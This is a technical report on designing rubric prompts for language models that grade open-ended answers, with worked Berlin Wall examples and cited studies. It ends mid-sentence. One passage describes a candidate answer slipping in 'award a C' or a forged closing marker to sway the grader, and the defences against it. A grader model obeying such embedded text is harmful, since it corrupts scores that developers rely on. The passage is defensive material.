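# Rubric prompts for language models that grade open-ended answers

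## What a grading prompt contains

A grading prompt instructs a language model to assess an answer. Developers write such prompts to score benchmarks or to reward a model during training, mainly for open-ended questions, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The model that receives the prompt is the *grader*, also called an LLM judge, autorater or autograder, and the answer it assesses is the *candidate answer*. Many grading prompts also include a *reference answer*, or gold answer, which someone has already accepted as correct.

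To see how much a grading prompt has to settle, suppose a model must grade four answers to the question "When did the Berlin Wall open, and why that night?" The reference answer is "9 November 1989, because an official mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once."

| | Candidate answer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | It opened on the night of 9 November 1989, after a party spokesman wrongly told reporters that East Germans could travel immediately. | Right date and right reason |
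| B | It opened on 9 November 1989. | Right date, no reason |
| C | 9 November 1988, because an official announced that Moscow had ordered the border opened. | Addresses both parts, with a wrong year and a false reason |
| D | The wall went up in August 1961, first as barbed wire and later as concrete slabs with watchtowers. | True facts about how the wall was built |

### Why comparing words falls short

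In the older way to grade such answers, a program compares strings. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* defines exact match as accepting only a response identical to the reference, and ROUGE and BLEU as counting the runs of consecutive words that the two texts share. The related F1 score balances the share of the response's words that occur in the reference against the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

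Exact match marks all four answers wrong. F1 is worse because it scores the false answer, C, above A and B. Without its article, the reference has 14 words. Answer A has 20 and shares 5 with the reference (9, November, 1989, that, travel), so it scores 10/34, or 0.29. Answer C has 12 words and shares 6, since it happens to follow the reference's phrasing, so it scores 12/26, or 0.46. Answer B has half the content of A but scores slightly higher, at 0.30.

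Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on short answers to reading-comprehension questions in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers from eight models as correct or incorrect, then correlated their marks with each automatic score. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 for three model graders. Changing the F1 score needed to pass raised F1's correlation to 0.45 at best. Some failures were trivial, such as an answer of 93.5% counting as no match for a reference of 93.5.

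Word overlap works well in some cases. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgments on the text questions, probably because so many of the answers are names. But these are system-level correlations, which compare the average scores of whole systems, so mistakes on single answers can cancel out. Ho and colleagues instead correlated scores answer by answer. A word-overlap score can therefore rank systems well on a dataset full of names and still misgrade a single answer, such as answer A.

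*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, switched to model graders because overlap scores tend to fail on abbreviations and synonyms, which are common in medical answers. It also rejected BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare meanings, on the grounds that small models lack the world knowledge of large ones.

String comparison still makes sense where only one wording is right, and it takes almost no compute. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers both string comparison and model graders. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* recommends a model grader for open-ended answers and for output too complex for pattern matching. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a cascade that runs quick checks first and calls a grader only on the answers that fail them. This works only if the quick checks never pass a wrong answer, which is hard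 to guarantee for a two-part question. For example, a search for the string "9 November 1989" would pass answer B, which gives no reason.

Researchers began using general-purpose language models as graders in 2023. In March, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* tested ChatGPT as a grader of summaries, with mixed results against ROUGE. In May, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* proposed giving a model the same instructions that human evaluators receive. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, gave the practice its usual name and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

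### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

That 80% figure concerns preferences between two answers. A grader can also give a score or a verdict to a single answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents both cases as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the grader, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. The judgment is pointwise when n = 1 and pairwise when n = 2.

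Comparing answers in pairs and scoring them one at a time both have drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Pairwise judgments also depend on the order in which the answers appear. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and can shift when the grader changes.

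More recent measurements differ on whether pairwise choice or single-answer scoring works better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single grader can tell systems apart given unlimited questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, pairwise choice reached 0.986. Single-answer scoring with a generic rubric reached between 0.60 and 0.79 on four question sets, or between 0.80 and 0.93 when Anand counted only current models as graders. In pairwise choice, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found pairwise choice less stable than single-answer scoring when an answer contained a distracting feature. Its graders were also reluctant to call ties between answers that the researchers had matched in quality, while single scores for the same answers were often identical.

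Anand's results support comparing answers in pairs when ranking chatbots by overall quality. But when a question has a known answer, preferring one answer to another doesn't show whether both are wrong. The graders discussed below score one answer at a time.

### A short prompt, part by part

Inspect's default template is a convenient example because it is short and complete. An earlier version of it is in *R/scorer-model.R*, a source file in the R package vitals. The table shows that version filled in for answer B.

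| Part | Wording or content in the template | Filled in for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "You are assessing a submitted answer on a given task based on a criterion." | Unchanged |
| Delimited data | Labelled fields between a marker that opens the data and a marker that closes it | The question about the Wall, then the text of answer B |
| Criterion | One more field inside the same markers | The reference answer |
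| Instructions | A question, "Does the submission meet the criterion?", and a choice between C for correct and I for incorrect | Unchanged |
| Output format | Reasoning first, then the word GRADE, a colon and one letter, with nothing after it | A short explanation and a grade |

The markers separate the text that the grader should assess from the instructions it should follow. Without them, a candidate answer could end with a sentence such as "this answer is correct, award a C", and the grader would have little to distinguish it from the developer's own words. Fixed markers are weak protection because an answer can contain a forged closing marker, so Inspect has since changed its template. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, each field now has its own pair of markers, and every marker includes a random eight-character code. Inspect generates the code after the candidate answer exists,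 so a forged marker cannot contain the right one. The new template also tells the grader to treat the question and answer as data to grade and not to follow instructions inside them.

Inspect fills the criterion field from the "target" column of the dataset, which can hold either a reference answer or a requirement such as "the answer should name Paris". A *criterion* is ordinarily one quality that the grader assesses, such as accuracy or relevance. A reference answer is not a criterion in this sense. It supplies the facts but does not settle how many of them an answer must include. If the dataset has no target, the field stays blank and the grader has no standard to apply. A developer who tests for a behaviour and has no right answer to supply can write the criterion into the template itself. UK AISI gives the example of a sycophancy test that marks a response correct if it pushes back on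 a user's false belief.

Inspect also has a more specific template for checking facts. It presents the reference as an expert answer, restricts the comparison to factual content and has the grader disregard style, grammar and punctuation. It ends with the question "Does the submission contain the content in the expert answer?" B should fail under that wording because the reason is missing, but it could pass or fail under the general template.

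The grader model is set outside the prompt and is also worth checking. If the developer names no grader, Inspect has the model under evaluation grade its own answers.

### Criteria, rubric, steps and examples

Longer prompts spell out what Inspect's template leaves to a single field. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* divides a prompt into an instruction, an evaluation section and the inputs. The evaluation section must include criteria and a rating rubric, and can also include a metric definition, evaluation steps and worked examples.

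The criteria name and define the qualities being graded. For the Berlin Wall question, one criterion might be accuracy, defined as agreement with the reference answer on both the date and the cause. The rating rubric lists the possible scores and explains each one. A *label* is one of a fixed set of verdicts, either numbers or words such as Correct, Partially Correct and Incorrect. Google uses "rubric" for the scale alone. From here on, this report uses *rubric* in its more common sense, the written criteria together with the description of what earns each label.

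These descriptions are hard to write well, as Google's own samples show. In a five-point rubric for summaries, the descriptions of 5 and 4 list the same four qualities and differ only in the words "very good" and "good". An expanded version adds a fifth quality, agreement with a reference summary, and gives a 4 to summaries that have only the other four. That may suit summaries, which can be good in many ways, but a similar rubric for the Berlin Wall question could give 4 out of 5 to a fluent, concise answer with the wrong year.

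Evaluation steps set the order of work. Google's sample for summaries has two: assess the response on each criterion, then score it by the rubric. The steps for the Berlin Wall question could be more concrete, such as finding the date in the candidate answer, comparing it with the reference, doing the same for the cause, and then choosing a label. The worked examples are sample responses, each with an explanation and a score. Google suggests starting with five to ten and says they can improve both the grader's judgment and the format of its output.

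All of this assumes a static rubric, which is the same for every question. Google Cloud recommends that newcomers start instead with adaptive rubrics, which its service generates separately for each prompt, and use static ones when they need a consistent standard across all prompts.

### What a bare request leaves open

A simpler prompt might contain only the question, a candidate answer and the sentence "rate this answer from 1 to 10". Answer A will do well on any sensible reading of that sentence, but the order of the other three depends on the grader's criteria for a good answer.

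| A good answer is one that … | Order of B, C and D |
|---|---|
| agrees with the reference answer | B first, then C and D level |
| contains no false statements | B and D level, then C |
| attempts every part of the question | C first, then B, then D |

All three readings are reasonable, and the bare request doesn't specify which one to use. A grader might also blend them, or apply one reading to answer C and another to answer D. A score of 6 would then look precise but have no clear meaning.

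Adding a reference answer does not fix this by itself. A starter example in OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature the company is now retiring, awards 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this gives answer A only 0.5, because its wording differs from the reference. Answer C might also earn 0.5. The prompt also omits the question, so the grader cannot check whether an answer addresses it. The guide later gives better advice, which is to check that the grader ranks sample answers in the order that human experts would. To run that check on the Berlin Wall answers, someone must first decide what that order is.

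How much the prompt matters depends on what changes. Ho and colleagues found that rewording had little effect on their graders, but their prompts already contained the important parts, a short gold answer and two defined labels. Anand made larger changes. On the same questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot tasks, Anand replaced a generic rubric and a 0–5 scale with the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers. Differences between the systems then accounted for 8.4% of the variation in scores, up from 4.8%, and the number of graders needed for a conventional level of reliability fell from 18 to 3. Because the template, scale and references all changed together, their separate effects are unknown. The experiment also measured how consistently graders separate systems, not whether their grades are right.

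Researchers check grades by comparing them with labels from people. They often report the result as *kappa*, which is agreement between two raters corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model graders with human annotators on 1,994 items. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and several of the model graders scored slightly higher, including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813.

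## Writing the criteria and deciding how many to judge at once

A vague criterion such as "quality" gives a grader little more guidance than a request for a score alone. A usable criterion needs a definition, a description of each level, a statement of what does not count, and examples near the boundaries between levels. The developer must then decide whether the grader judges all the criteria in one request (*whole-rubric grading*) or each in its own request (*per-criterion grading*).

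### What goes into a usable criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source grading framework, takes its advice on criteria from educational testing. Each criterion should cover a single quality. "The response is accurate and well-written" covers two, so a middling score could mean that the response is accurate but badly written, or that it is well written but inaccurate. Descriptions of each score level should name observable features, such as citing at least three peer-reviewed sources, and avoid verdicts such as "excellent research". Each criterion should also measure what the developer cares about, not an easy stand-in such as length.

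*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for yes-or-no criteria. Its annotators wrote two to ten criteria for each question, each with exactly one requirement. They worked from the question alone, because someone who has seen the answers may write criteria that favour one of them. They also included requirements that the question only implies, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents.

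*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reproduces an essay rubric that relies on adjectives, like Google's sample rubric for summaries. Its top three levels require "outstanding", "strong" and "competent" critical thinking. Such wording can sometimes work. With this rubric, GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' by about 12% of the scale on average. But essay scoring is a familiar task with established conventions, and a grader has less to guide it when the criterion is specific to one product or dataset.

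The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes every score in its rubrics to make clear what each one means, despite some evidence that graders match people better without descriptions. Even expert humans struggled to apply five separate levels to certain criteria, so the report uses yes-or-no judgments for those. Writing the descriptions is therefore a useful test of the scale. If the author can't say how a 3 differs from a 4, the scale has too many levels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one automatic grader never chose the middle level on two criteria whose descriptions stated yes-or-no properties, though the paper didn't test whether the wording caused this.

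The prompt should also settle cases that a reasonable grader could decide either way. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used a yes-or-no prompt that does this well in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. One sample question is whether every sentence uses the second person, and a single exception makes the answer no. Another is whether the second sentence is a compound sentence, and the answer is no if the text has only one sentence.

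Worked examples can show where a criterion's boundaries lie, though their effect varies. Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash to grade students' chemistry answers on 27 yes-or-no criteria. Adding five labelled examples corrected 54 of 819 decisions and introduced 32 new errors, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. In single runs on a chatbot dataset, removing the examples lowered GPT-5.4 nano's performance by 2.7 percentage points but raised that of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B by 2.1.

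Explaining the examples in a rubric may matter more than how many there are. Huynh and colleagues took three rubrics for scoring essays overall, each with 10 to 18 examples, and cut each to three examples. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters fell on the two rubrics whose examples came with explanations and rose on the one whose examples had none. The rubrics also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

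### Rewriting one criterion step by step

A weak criterion for the question "When did the Berlin Wall open, and why that night?" might read "Quality: how good is the answer, from 1 to 5?" The developer can fix it in stages.

Suppose the developer mainly wants to know whether the answer is right. The criterion can then name that one quality: "Accuracy: does the answer agree with the reference answer?" Good prose no longer earns credit. But the criterion still doesn't settle how to grade answer B, which agrees with the reference on the date but gives no reason.

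The definition should name both points in the reference: the date (9 November 1989) and the cause (an official's mistaken announcement that new travel rules applied at once). Under this definition, B makes one of the two points. C makes neither because it gives the wrong year and a false reason, and D makes neither because it describes how the wall was built.

Counting correct points gives three levels, but "9 November 1989, on orders from Moscow" then ties with B, because each has one correct point, even though the first also contains a falsehood. A developer who thinks a false cause is worse than a missing one needs to state that in the level descriptions.

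A sentence in the prompt can exclude differences that should not affect the grade, such as different wording or a detail that the reference lacks. Without it, a strict grader might mark Answer A down for mentioning "a party spokesman" where the reference has "an official".

The best examples to include in a rubric are boundary cases, which two colleagues would grade differently. Each needs a short reason for its grade so that the grader can apply the same decision to other answers.

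| Part | Finished wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Accuracy is agreement with the reference answer on two points: the date (9 November 1989) and the cause (an official mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once). |
| Full | States both points and contradicts neither. |
| Partial | States one point and does not contradict the other. |
| None | States neither point, or contradicts the reference on either. |
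| Does not count | Wording, style, length, and extra detail that does not conflict with the reference. |
| Example: Partial | "In November 1989, after an official wrongly said that new travel rules applied at once." The cause is right but the day is missing. |
| Example: None | "9 November 1989, on orders from Moscow." The date is right but the cause contradicts the reference. |

Answer A now earns Full, B earns Partial, and C and D earn None. Another developer could reasonably give the Moscow answer Partial. The prompt needs to specify which grade such an answer gets, so that the grader doesn't decide differently from one answer to the next.

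### The case for separate requests

The finished criterion covers two points, and most rubrics cover several qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch argue against judging them all in one request because of what psychologists call the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality tends to influence judgments of the others. Their framework therefore sends a separate request for each criterion, and its default prompt tells the grader not to let the answer's overall quality influence the verdict.

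Separate scores also make errors easier to find. On the chatbot dataset, Gemini 3 Flash caught 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too wordy. A single overall score would have hidden this weakness. But a grader can report separate scores within one request, so this supports separate scores more than separate requests. Rao and Callison-Burch rely on earlier work for whether to use separate requests. Their own sensitivity tests varied the examples, the order of the options and the number of graders, but did not compare joint with separate requests.

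The main drawback of judging each criterion in a separate request is the extra time and money. A rubric with six criteria needs six requests per answer, or 18 with three graders. Running them in parallel saves time, and caching the shared text saves some money.

### Essay scoring and instruction following

Huynh and colleagues compared the two designs directly on two tasks, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders. The first was scoring school essays written for three assignments. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a companion dataset supplied human scores for four or five separate criteria. The second was checking whether model outputs followed instructions. This task used 50 instructions with five outputs each. Three experts had given every output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about the instruction's individual requirements.

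The graders judged the separate criteria in three ways:

- **One request:** the original criteria, all together.
- **Separate requests:** the original criteria, one at a time.
- **Edited:** one at a time, with any available background on how the human raters worked and three scored examples (high, medium and low).

The human scores always came from the original rubrics. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which compares how two raters order the same items by checking, for every pair of answers, whether both raters put the same one higher. If people rank A above B above C and the grader ranks A above C above B, they agree on two pairs (A–B and A–C) and disagree on one (B–C), so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

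Many essays share a score, so the formula must allow for ties:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂))

P is the number of pairs that the human raters and the grader put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the human raters tied, and T₂ is the number that only the grader tied. Tau depends only on order, so a grader that scores every essay one point too low can still get a perfect tau. Huynh and colleagues chose tau because graders often use a narrower or shifted part of the scale.

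The table shows tau for the five criteria of the first essay assignment and for the yes-or-no questions on instruction following.

| | GPT-4o, one request | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, one request | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
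| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.512 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |
| Instruction following | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Judging each essay criterion in a separate request helped Llama more consistently than it helped GPT-4o. Llama agreed with people significantly better on 11 of the 13 criteria across the three assignments when it judged them separately, and on none when it judged them together. For GPT-4o, separate requests were significantly better on six criteria and significantly worse on four. Most of the differences were small.

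On instruction following, the difference was large for both models. Agreement was very low when the grader answered all the questions in one request, because it answered yes far too often. Separate requests brought its mix of answers closer to the human experts'.

The separate and edited conditions both used one request per criterion, so the difference between them reflects the added background and examples. These edits raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria, including ideas (from 0.474 to 0.552). But Llama's agreement fell significantly on three criteria, including word choice (from 0.547 to 0.507), and rose significantly on only two. The edits helped little with instruction following. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the examples for that task came from other instructions, with different questions.

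The order of criteria may matter when a model judges them all in one request. On the second essay assignment, GPT-4o's agreement on the four criteria, in order, was 0.696, 0.677, 0.595 and 0.652 with a joint request, and 0.673, 0.662, 0.627 and 0.669 with separate requests. Agreement was lowest on the third criterion, language, in both cases, but the drop was smaller with separate requests. Language therefore seems harder to judge either way, and its place in the list may add to the difficulty. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) also found that reversing or rewording the criteria tends to shift the scores of graders that work from the raw rubric.

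Human disagreement limited all of these results, and a better prompt cannot make up for a criterion that people apply inconsistently. GPT-4o's tau with the three experts was 0.792 when they all gave an output the same overall score and 0.220 when all three gave different scores.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for splitting. They tested five ways to build a grader:

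- **Single rubric:** the whole rubric in one request.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed.
- **List of items:** the grader judges each required element of an answer in its own request, with a yes or a no, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** OpenAI's o4-mini breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
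- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for prompt wording that lowers the error on synthetic answers.

The four benchmarks, all with expert scores, were PERSUADE (student essays), HarmBench (safety), and BioTAQ and TwistDNA (both biology). The measure was normalised mean absolute error, where lower is better. It is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale.

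The report's main finding is that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points against baseline graders. The baselines also used a single rubric but with weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA, and Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading, on HarmBench). The gain therefore comes from using a better model and is little evidence about rubric design. Comparing the methods requires using the same model for each. In each cell of the table, the first number is the error with a single rubric, and the second is the error after splitting.

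| Grader | PERSUADE, decomposed | HarmBench, decomposed | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
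| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

Criteria decomposition did worse in all ten comparisons, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. The list of items did worse in every comparison on TwistDNA but helped the three smaller models on BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required elements. BioTAQ has only 48 answers, and only Haiku's improvement was large relative to the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have difficulty handling many criteria at once.

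Cost also favours the single rubric. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in about ten seconds for $0.19.

### How both studies can be right

Huynh and colleagues used criteria that people had written and scored, so each of the grader's judgments could be compared with a human score. But in RAND's decomposition, o4-mini generated the subcriteria, and the experts had scored only the whole. The RAND method closest to per-criterion grading is the list of items, which kept the experts' own elements and had mixed results.

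They also differ in how the parts became a total. In their table, Huynh and colleagues compare each criterion with human scores for that criterion, so the agreement figures involve no total. RAND's decomposition needed a weighted sum, with weights tuned on 85 synthetic answers. The tuning seems to have transferred badly to real essays. With the structure RAND used for essays, the three smaller models had errors of 0.090 to 0.110 on synthetic essays and 0.142 to 0.180 on real ones. The synthetic essays may also have been easier, since RAND kept only those on which two models agreed on the score.

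A weighted sum can also lose rules from the original rubric. Suppose a rubric for the Berlin Wall question gives no credit to any answer with the wrong year. A model might split that rubric into three equally weighted criteria: accuracy, coverage of both parts and clarity. Answer C fails on accuracy but passes the other two, so it scores 67%.

Huynh and colleagues found that combining separate essay scores into an overall ranking sometimes matched human judgments less well than asking for an overall score directly. Their combined ranking placed one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On the first assignment, this ranking had a tau of 0.279 with the human overall scores, or 0.401 with the edited rubrics, compared with 0.437 when GPT-4o gave an overall score directly. The gap was smaller or absent on the other two assignments, and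 Llama's results were mixed. Part of the loss arises because the overall rubric and the separate criteria don't cover quite the same qualities. Still, both studies are compatible with the idea that splitting can improve the judgment of each part but worsen the total.

The studies also use different measures, and GPT-4o is the only model they share. A split grader that orders essays well but scores them all too low could have a high tau and still a large mean absolute error, because tau ignores a constant bias. Tau also has a lower maximum for yes-or-no labels. If people answer yes to half the questions, half of all pairs are tied in the human labels, and a grader whose scores never tie can reach at most √0.5, or about 0.71. The 0.464 for GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on instruction following is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.536 for its overall scores.

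Other researchers kept the criteria fixed and changed only the number of requests, with conflicting results. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) had models score graduate students' English writing on nine criteria. The models tended to agree with people more when they judged each criterion separately. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of answers on five criteria in seven languages. They measured agreement with human preferences using macro-F1, an average of F1 scores that gives equal weight to "first answer", "second answer" and "tie". Separate requests lowered macro-F1 by a negligible 0.2 points on average. But when the models also had to write a reason for each verdict, separate requests lowered it for all twelve, by 3.0 points on average.

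### When the grader cannot judge a criterion

A grader that must choose a level will choose one even when the text gives it nothing to judge. Autorubric therefore adds a third verdict, "cannot assess", to the usual "met" and "unmet". Its default prompt reserves this verdict for problems such as garbled text or a missing attachment. If an answer lacks what the criterion requires, the verdict is "unmet". Answer B gives no reason, so the criterion that requires one is "unmet".

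The developer must then decide how "cannot assess" affects the score. Autorubric multiplies each criterion's result by its weight, adds the products, and divides by the total weight of the criteria that count. Suppose the date and the cause are separate criteria with equal weight, and a technical fault cuts an answer off after "It opened on 9 November 1989 because". The date is right, but the grader cannot assess the cause.

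| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the criterion | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Give half credit | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Give no credit | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.50 |

Autorubric skips the criterion by default, so the damaged answer gets full marks while answer B gets half. Skipping makes sense when the test is at fault, as with a missing attachment. But if models can produce unreadable answers themselves, skipping rewards them for it. In either case, the developer should report how often the verdict occurs.

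### Rubrics written by models

Writing criteria by hand for thousands of questions is slow, so many systems, such as Google Cloud's adaptive rubrics, have a model write them. In the evidence so far, model-written rubrics fall well short of human-written ones on hard cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose pairs in which surface features can mislead, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Each model chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with a human-written one. GPT-5.1 matched the human preference in 51.5% of cases with no rubric, 54.6% with its own rubric and 82.9% with the human one. For all seven models in this comparison, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

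More computation did not close the gap, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubrics.

The model-written rubrics mostly contained the wrong criteria. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria that each method produced matched none of the human criteria. In one case, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate. The model's rubric covered the arithmetic, so the grader preferred an answer that made up a 3% rate.

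Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off at around 85%, partly because graders sometimes found that an answer failed an essential requirement but still chose it for its better explanation.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of answers from the JudgeBench benchmark. It chose correctly in 55.6% of cases without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question alone. When it could see sample answers while writing the rubrics, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Shen and colleagues then split any criterion that more than two of the sample answers met, removed criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers or repeated others, and reduced the weight of criteria that tended to agree. These changes raised accuracy to 73.3%.

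*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models write criteria that describe good answers in general, such as clarity and completeness. Two answers of similar quality will often both meet such criteria, so the criteria can't separate them. Sun and colleagues instead had a model extract criteria from about 36,600 pairs in which people had preferred one answer, and kept the criteria that best explained the preferences. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, this reduced the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3, although a gap of almost nine points remained on safety questions. When Sun and colleagues reproduced Shen and colleagues' method on the same benchmark, it reached 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for rubrics that the grader wrote without refinement, so a method that works on one set of hard pairs may not work on another.

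All three of these studies had graders choose between two answers. RAND tested metaprompting on single-answer scoring, and its results are also a reason for caution. When a model rewrote the essay rubric, GPT-4.1's error barely changed, from 0.134 to 0.131. When a model rewrote the HarmBench rubric, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. A reference answer may reduce this risk, since it already determines much of what the rubric must contain, but none of these studies tested that.

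A model is probably most useful here for expanding on general criteria that people choose. Among Zhang and colleagues' five methods, the one that started this way recovered more of the human criteria than the others did. A person should still check the result for missing requirements, which are harder to notice than bad ones.

### Choosing between one request and several

Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default, and the evidence supports this when the grader is a capable model and the result is one overall score. A single rubric is cheaper to run, and nobody has to invent weights.

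Judging each criterion separately is worth the extra requests when someone will use the individual scores, when the rubric is a long list of yes-or-no items, or when the grader is a small model. The criteria should then come from people, and any requirement that overrides the others should be a condition rather than another weight in a sum. The developer should test both separate and combined judging on answers that people have already graded, because the better choice varied between models even on the same essays.

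For the Berlin Wall question, a single accuracy verdict depends on both the date and the cause, so they belong in one request. If the developer also wants to report whether an answer addresses the question, that criterion should have its own request.

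## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

A grading prompt that includes a reference answer must still define what counts as agreeing with it. The grading prompt for SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, has one of the most complete definitions. Later benchmarks and experiments have reused this prompt.

### The SimpleQA grading prompt

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, print their whole grading prompt. It opens with the labels CORRECT, INCORRECT and NOT_ATTEMPTED. For each label, it gives between three and seven sample answers, then explains why the label applies. All the samples answer the same question, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and has the reference answer "Malia and Sasha". The prompt then gives notes on special cases, such as numbers and typing errors, followed by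 the new question, its reference answer and the candidate answer. The grader replies with a single letter.

The labels depend on whether the answer contains the information in the reference and whether it contradicts any of it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates this with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, where the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst".

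| Label | Contains the whole reference | Contradicts the reference | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
| Incorrect | Yes or no | Yes | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | No | No | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The first sample adds goal times that aren't in the reference, but they don't make the answer wrong. The second sample is wrong because it also names van Dijk, and it would still be wrong if it expressed doubt about him.

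Incomplete answers are harder to classify. In the prompt's samples, the bare answer "Malia." is Incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child is Not attempted. Neither contains the whole reference answer, and the labels presumably differ because the bare name implies a complete answer. Answer B to the Berlin Wall question, which gives the date but no reason, is Not attempted according to the definitions but Incorrect by analogy with "Malia." The first label would put it with answer D, which gives neither the date nor the reason. SimpleQA mostly avoids this problem because its questions have single short answers, but a developer who uses the prompt for two-part questions will run into it.

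Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader's accuracy, but they read 300 graded answers, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two of the labels. In another check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues read the 56 and found that 15 were right. Those 15 errors are only 1.5% of the 1,000 answers but more than a quarter of the Incorrect labels. When most answers are right, a grader with a low error rate can still be wrong about a large share of the answers it marks incorrect.

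### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, corrected some references and revised the grading prompt. To find the prompt's weak points, they had the grader assess each response ten times with a high randomness setting, then read the responses whose ten grades disagreed most. Four kinds of answer caused trouble:

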